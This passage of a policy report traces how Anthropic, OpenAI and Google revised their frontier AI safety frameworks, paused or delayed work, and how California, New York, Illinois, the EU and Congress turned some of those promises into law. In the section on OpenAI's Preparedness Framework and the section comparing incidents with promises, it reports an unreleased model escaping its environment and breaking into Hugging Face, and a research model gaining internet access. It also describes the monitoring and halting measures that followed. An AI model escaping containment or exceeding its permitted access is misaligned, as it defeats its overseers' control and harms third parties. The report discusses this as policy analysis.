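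### The later versions and a threshold that moved

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause even when nothing required it to, and in the current text Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Version 3.2 made the policy stricter by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, ask for outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public risk report, but it also lets the company share the full text with as few as 200 employees, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance.

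The most important revisions concern AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold for such AI met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times a year, and doubling the speed would raise it to 81 times (9 × 9).

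Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both made the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.1 specified that progress itself must double, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold isn't met if progress stays at its old pace, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI. Suppose the old pace was a ninefold gain a year, human researchers alone would now achieve only a threefold gain, and AI help restores the old pace. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect runaway acceleration.

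METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, days before its shares went on sale, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the main threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document published the day before the filing had concluded that Anthropic's newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

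Under the 2025 text, a finding like this would have required much stronger security, and a pause if that security wasn't ready. Under version 3.4, it mainly requires Anthropic to pursue goals on its roadmap and submit its risk reports to outside review. Anthropic showed good faith by giving METR extensive private information for its review before declaring the threshold met. Anthropic could redact what METR published, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

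### A delay that no promise required

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was delayed by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve its work on alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

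Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it raises the question of whether a short delay hurts a company as much as the case for version 3.0 assumed.

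In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that if it ever thought otherwise, "we would stop". That statement is all that remains of the original promise, and it includes no threshold or test that an outsider could apply.

The essay also contains a new first commitment. Amodei wants a law to stop companies from immediately using each powerful model to build the next one. Nolan reports that Amodei has in mind a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The promise is narrow, easy to state and experimental, and Amodei openly hopes it will grow into a legal duty for all companies.

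He did not persuade his critics. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the 19th, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. They mainly objected to AI that improves itself, so the rewritten policy alone does not explain their anger.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

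OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. OpenAI used it to score models as low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons, persuasion and acting autonomously. The company could release a model only if every score was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing a model only if no score was still critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has only two levels. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. This version is narrower because it dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks.

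The 2025 version also added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's were at the time, because Anthropic could relax its own requirements before a rival had released anything. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

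The framework had its first serious test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for hacking in a forthcoming model called Astra. A model rated Critical can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Internal work that fell short of the new security standard had to stop. OpenAI didn't use its escape clause, and it treated an uncertain result as positive, much as Anthropic had done with the weapons threshold.

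Another event that summer makes it harder to judge how much effect the framework had. A different unreleased model had escaped OpenAI's closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites both the break-in and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued.

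OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In between, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this a goal because it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft.

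By 18 November OpenAI had turned some of this into procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a review between stages. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Incidents compared with promises

Five occasions on which Anthropic or OpenAI tightened its practice give a rough test of whether incidents achieve more than promises.

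| Date | What the company did | What prompted it | Did its policy require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards | A model that might help to make weapons | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI restricted work on Astra | A possible Critical rating for hacking | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra | Partly |
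| September 2026 | OpenAI paused its most advanced training and evaluation | A model's access to the internet | Not clearly |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next model | No incident, by its own account | No |

The promises worked for dangers the companies had foreseen. OpenAI's framework anticipated a model that was very good at hacking, so the company had a procedure ready. But for models below the Critical level, its safeguards applied mainly at release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal work. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models, when used in research, from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored limited access and reviewed the affected work case by case.

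The break-in also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on the uses the company thought most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models above a certain capability. Staff are expected to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. None of its earlier published promises had led the company to accept this substantial recurring cost.

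In this small sample, incidents widened the range of what companies controlled faster than policy revisions had. But the promises may have affected how OpenAI responded. A company that already has thresholds, a safety group and a board committee can decide to stop within days, when it might otherwise spend those days arguing about who is in charge. Companies also choose which explanation to publish. OpenAI had commercial reasons to present a forced repair as a responsible pause, and outsiders can't see how much of the work would have stopped anyway.

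OpenAI's changes also show a weakness of comparing texts, because the company adopted new safeguards before adding them to its policy, the reverse of the usual decoupling. In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to include the safeguards, and in late September it was still working on a framework for them. A reader who compared only the 2023 and 2025 versions would conclude that the company had mostly loosened its rules. But until a practice is in the policy, the company can drop it without recording the change in a changelog.

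Both companies have since asked for rules that would bind their rivals, as the theory of lone pledgers predicts. Amodei's essay proposes a law. OpenAI has called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively. Its proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or how a company would pass.

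### From one framework to twelve

Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026, many of them after the Seoul promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such documents tend to include conditions for halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards do, and procedures for updating the policy. Coverage therefore grew a great deal, as Anthropic had hoped when it published the original.

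Google DeepMind's framework shows that companies also copied escape clauses. Under the first version, published in May 2024, Google might pause development or release if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. The second, published on 4 February 2025, recommended security levels for each threshold and began to address models that might deceive their developers. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, with a warning that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them. A third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk and extended safety reviews to some models that only Google's staff would use.

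Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, Google made its commitments conditional in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy can't have caused Google's and OpenAI's changes, because it came a year after them. Anthropic's 2024 clause could have caused them, though three companies worried about the same competitors might also have arrived at similar wording independently.

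### Promises about military use

On the day that Google DeepMind published its second framework, Google deleted a promise it had made almost seven years earlier. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. When Google dropped the promise, its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. The employees who had won the promise had no way to enforce it, and because Google changed its principles openly, it hadn't deceived anyone in the way that the FTC punishes.

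OpenAI had moved in the same direction in January 2024, when it removed a general ban on military uses from its rules for customers but kept a ban on developing weapons. Anthropic also made exceptions for government agencies that year and went on to work with the American military, but it still barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

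In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded an end to those limits, and Anthropic refused in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages defence contractors from using its products. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one.

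It is hard to explain both decisions with a simple theory of when companies keep promises. Refusing the Pentagon was expensive, and no rival was bound to do the same. One likely difference is that the military limits were narrow and clear enough that everybody would have known if Anthropic had broken them, while nobody could say for certain when a model had crossed a threshold that called for a pause. It was also easier to put an upper limit on the losses from refusing. Anthropic stood to lose government customers and some contractors, but it believed that a long pause could end its place among the leading developers.

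The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This may lead other developers that want defence contracts to leave such limits out of their policies from the start.

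## AI pledges that became law and those that did not

State and European laws have made some of the AI companies' promises compulsory and left others voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine a developer for breaking its own framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already covers the same kinds of models.

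| Duty | Was it a promise first? | Where it is law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and sixteen companies in Seoul in 2024 | California; New York and Illinois from 2027; the EU code requires one for the regulator |
| Follow the framework | Yes, usually by implication | California; New York from 2027; the EU code |
| Report serious incidents | Only loosely, as a 2023 promise to share information about risks | California, within 15 days; New York from 2027, within 72 hours; the EU |
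| Admit outside auditors | Rarely before September 2026, though many companies let outsiders test models | Illinois from 2028; the EU code asks for outside evaluators in some cases |
| Pause if safeguards are missing | Yes, in Seoul and in several companies' frameworks | Neither California nor New York; the EU code, with the company judging the risk |

### How California's law shrank

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, went much further. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down completely. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing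 used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a risky setting. He then appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 adopted some of their recommendations. Legislators narrowed SB 53 too, "to address opposition concerns", in the committee's words.

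| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risk assessments of models used only by staff | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Incidents to report | Some counted even if they did no harm | Most count only if they cause harm |

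Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it. The analysis doesn't link particular cuts to particular groups. Anthropic supported the bill, as DuPont had supported a stricter treaty on CFCs. A company that already publishes a framework gives up little when a law requires its rivals to do the same.

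The last change in the table excludes much of what went wrong at AI companies in 2026 from the reporting requirement. The final text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires developers to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if death or injury results. Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report that its model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

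### What a duty to follow your own policy achieves

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address, including danger thresholds, security and the use of outside evaluators, but it doesn't set a standard for any of them. According to the committee's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a framework with weak thresholds could satisfy the law. The state's attorney general can, however, sue a developer that doesn't follow the framework it has published.

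SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes a retreat more visible but doesn't stop it. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and nothing in it appears to have prevented that. Anthropic's published explanation was much like what the law requires.

The legal duty to follow a framework also gives companies a reason to promise less, as the FTC's cases against broken privacy policies did. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations. If that framework contains fewer promises than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the duty may not cover the policy's additional promises. The attorney general could still act if Anthropic made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic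 risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The leading developers already published frameworks, so the law mainly added requirements to report incidents, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, and protect employees who report dangers. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes the rule on deceptive models as a world first. The fines are small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large.

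SB 53 requires more of large companies that had published little. But a developer with a very powerful model and revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to publish a framework. It has to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, though it must also report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill included a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied against it (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would make her changes the next year. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) found that the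 changes brought the act closer to California's law. They also applied the heaviest duties to fewer companies by using revenue to define a large developer (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original article and removed the ban on risky releases. Much of the wording matches California's, but New York is stricter in a few respects. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. A large developer must also register with a new state office and help fund that office before operating a frontier model in New York. But the definition of an incident is the same as California's, so the shorter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

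Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic had already promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but few other companies had promised anything similar. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors as part of the September accord, two months after Illinois passed its law. The accord's deadline is earlier than the law's, so some companies may hire auditors before the law requires it.

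### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet these duties. As with the EU's disinformation code, companies can decline to sign but must still obey the underlying law.

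OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The code goes further than the state laws on the most demanding promise, which is to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the serious risks acceptable. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but several American companies have since weakened it in their own policies. The company still decides what counts as acceptable under the code, but in Europe a regulator can question its reasoning. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of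 worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

The public learns less from the European system. Wiener's office points out that under it, companies send detailed safety plans privately to a government agency, while California requires less detailed plans but makes companies publish them.

### Whether the promises helped the laws or limited them

The state laws are good evidence that the promises helped. California's legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", and New York's used almost the same words. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Legislators could require a kind of document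 that already existed, so opponents had trouble arguing that it was impossible to produce.

In their findings, legislators in both states also wrote that not all developers were disclosing enough, so disclosure had to be mandatory. As with online privacy, they were responding both to what companies had done and to what they had failed to do.

The alternative reading is that the companies' promises led legislators to settle for disclosure. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated the models themselves, but signed SB 53, which mostly regulates what companies publish. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York then dropped its ban on risky releases and moved towards California's text. If no company had published a framework, legislators might have had to write their own safety standards.

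But legislators might also have passed nothing. In his veto message, as the committee quotes it, Newsom criticised the design of SB 1047 and didn't argue that voluntary frameworks made the bill unnecessary. The record shows that industry groups opposed the bills and legislators narrowed them, which could have happened with or without company promises.

Audits and pauses fit neither reading. Neither California nor New York wrote the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models into law, while Illinois required yearly audits that hardly any company had promised. The burden on companies explains this pattern somewhat better than their earlier promises do. Publishing a document is cheap, an audit costs more, and holding back a finished model could put a developer behind its competitors. On this evidence, the frameworks led to a ratchet for disclosure, and Illinois then went further by building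 more on other states' laws than on companies' promises.

### Bills that failed in Congress

Congress has not made any of the five duties law. In September 2026 two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no member objects.

On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to approve his AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company rather than the government. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He feared that such an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

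On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

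One objection doesn't show that most senators opposed either bill, and Warner said he had spoken to no member of either party who thought the Senate shouldn't act. The slower route through committee had also stalled. Cruz had been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that there would be no committee action before the November election.

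Warner's attempt came on the day President Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord. After meeting the president and the executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation and did not commit to any legislation. He praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its layers of internal and external review. This is some of the most direct evidence in the AI record that self-regulation pre-empts law, because a leading legislator cited a voluntary commitment when asked about legislation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for record stock market flotations would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price.

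However, the accord can't explain everything that happened that day. Everett and Gold published their report on the stalled talks before the White House meeting began. Cruz's stated reasons for blocking Warner's bill concerned who would hold power, not the accord. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, described a process for Congress to bring the industry together and find out which "self-imposed regs" it could live with. If Congress follows his approach, the companies' promises could both shape and limit a law.

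Some companies have asked for laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of the Senate talks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make developers admit outside evaluators into their development work. Amodei had called for a similar arrangement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that such evaluators can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted standards for measuring safety and a duty to fix whatever the evaluators found, and warned that the evaluations could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

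The executive branch has intervened in model releases without a new law. In June 2026, for example, it applied export controls to two Anthropic models. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the executive branch's voluntary framework for testing models before release was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats were asking for it. Warner's 45-day rule would have made early access a public and permanent requirement.

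### Attempts to displace the state laws

Congress could also displace the state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. This is legal pre-emption, which is separate from pre-emption by self-regulation. SB 53 includes a provision that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the failure of that year's effort to opposition among Republicans. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with a plan for national legislation. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found that the plan exposed divisions among Republicans and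 gave Congress no clear route to a law. Cruz still insists that any federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

A company's support for federal regulation is therefore hard to interpret without the details. If Congress required every large developer to publish a framework and barred states from requiring anything else, coverage would grow from a few states to the whole country, but the Illinois audits would disappear. A company could sincerely support that law and end up with fewer duties than before.

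The California and New York laws offer a milder way to avoid duplication. Each state can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is roughly as strict or stricter. That standard could even be a voluntary guidance document, but a company that chose to rely on it would violate state law by failing to meet it.

### Antitrust limits on joint promises

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If several AI companies agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat this much like an agreement between manufacturers to limit production. Agreeing on a way to test models is probably safer, because each company still decides what to release and when. The Seoul commitments also let each company set its own thresholds, so one company's decision to hold back a model didn't depend on an agreed schedule.

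On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming, according to the Associated Press, that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Executives who separately reach the same opinion haven't made an agreement, even if they announce it in the same week. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is closer to an illegal agreement, and many of the companies' recent safety promises depend on what rivals do.

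Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. That November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Under an exemption, companies allowed to discuss when to release models could also use those discussions to protect their profits.

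Companies have much more freedom to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, because courts generally protect efforts to petition the government. A pause that would be legally risky as a private agreement would be lawful if Congress required it. Companies that want a slowdown therefore have another reason to seek legislation, besides the fear of losing business to rivals. The legal risk may also help explain why joint promises cover tests and auditors more often than delays, though delays are also more expensive.

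### Using companies' own words against them

Public warnings about AI's dangers carry a different legal risk. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

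This goes beyond the FTC's cases over broken privacy promises, because the nonprofits can use warnings that the executives sincerely believe. But a warning about what a technology might do doesn't prove that a particular company is acting unfairly by developing it, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to regulate mainly through disclosure.

In one suit, subscribers sued companies whose leaders had supported slowing down, and in the other, nonprofits sued many of the same companies for carrying on. Lawyers could respond to both by advising executives to say less in public about the dangers. SB 53 limits how far a company can follow that advice. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and it can't lawfully mislead the public about what it found.
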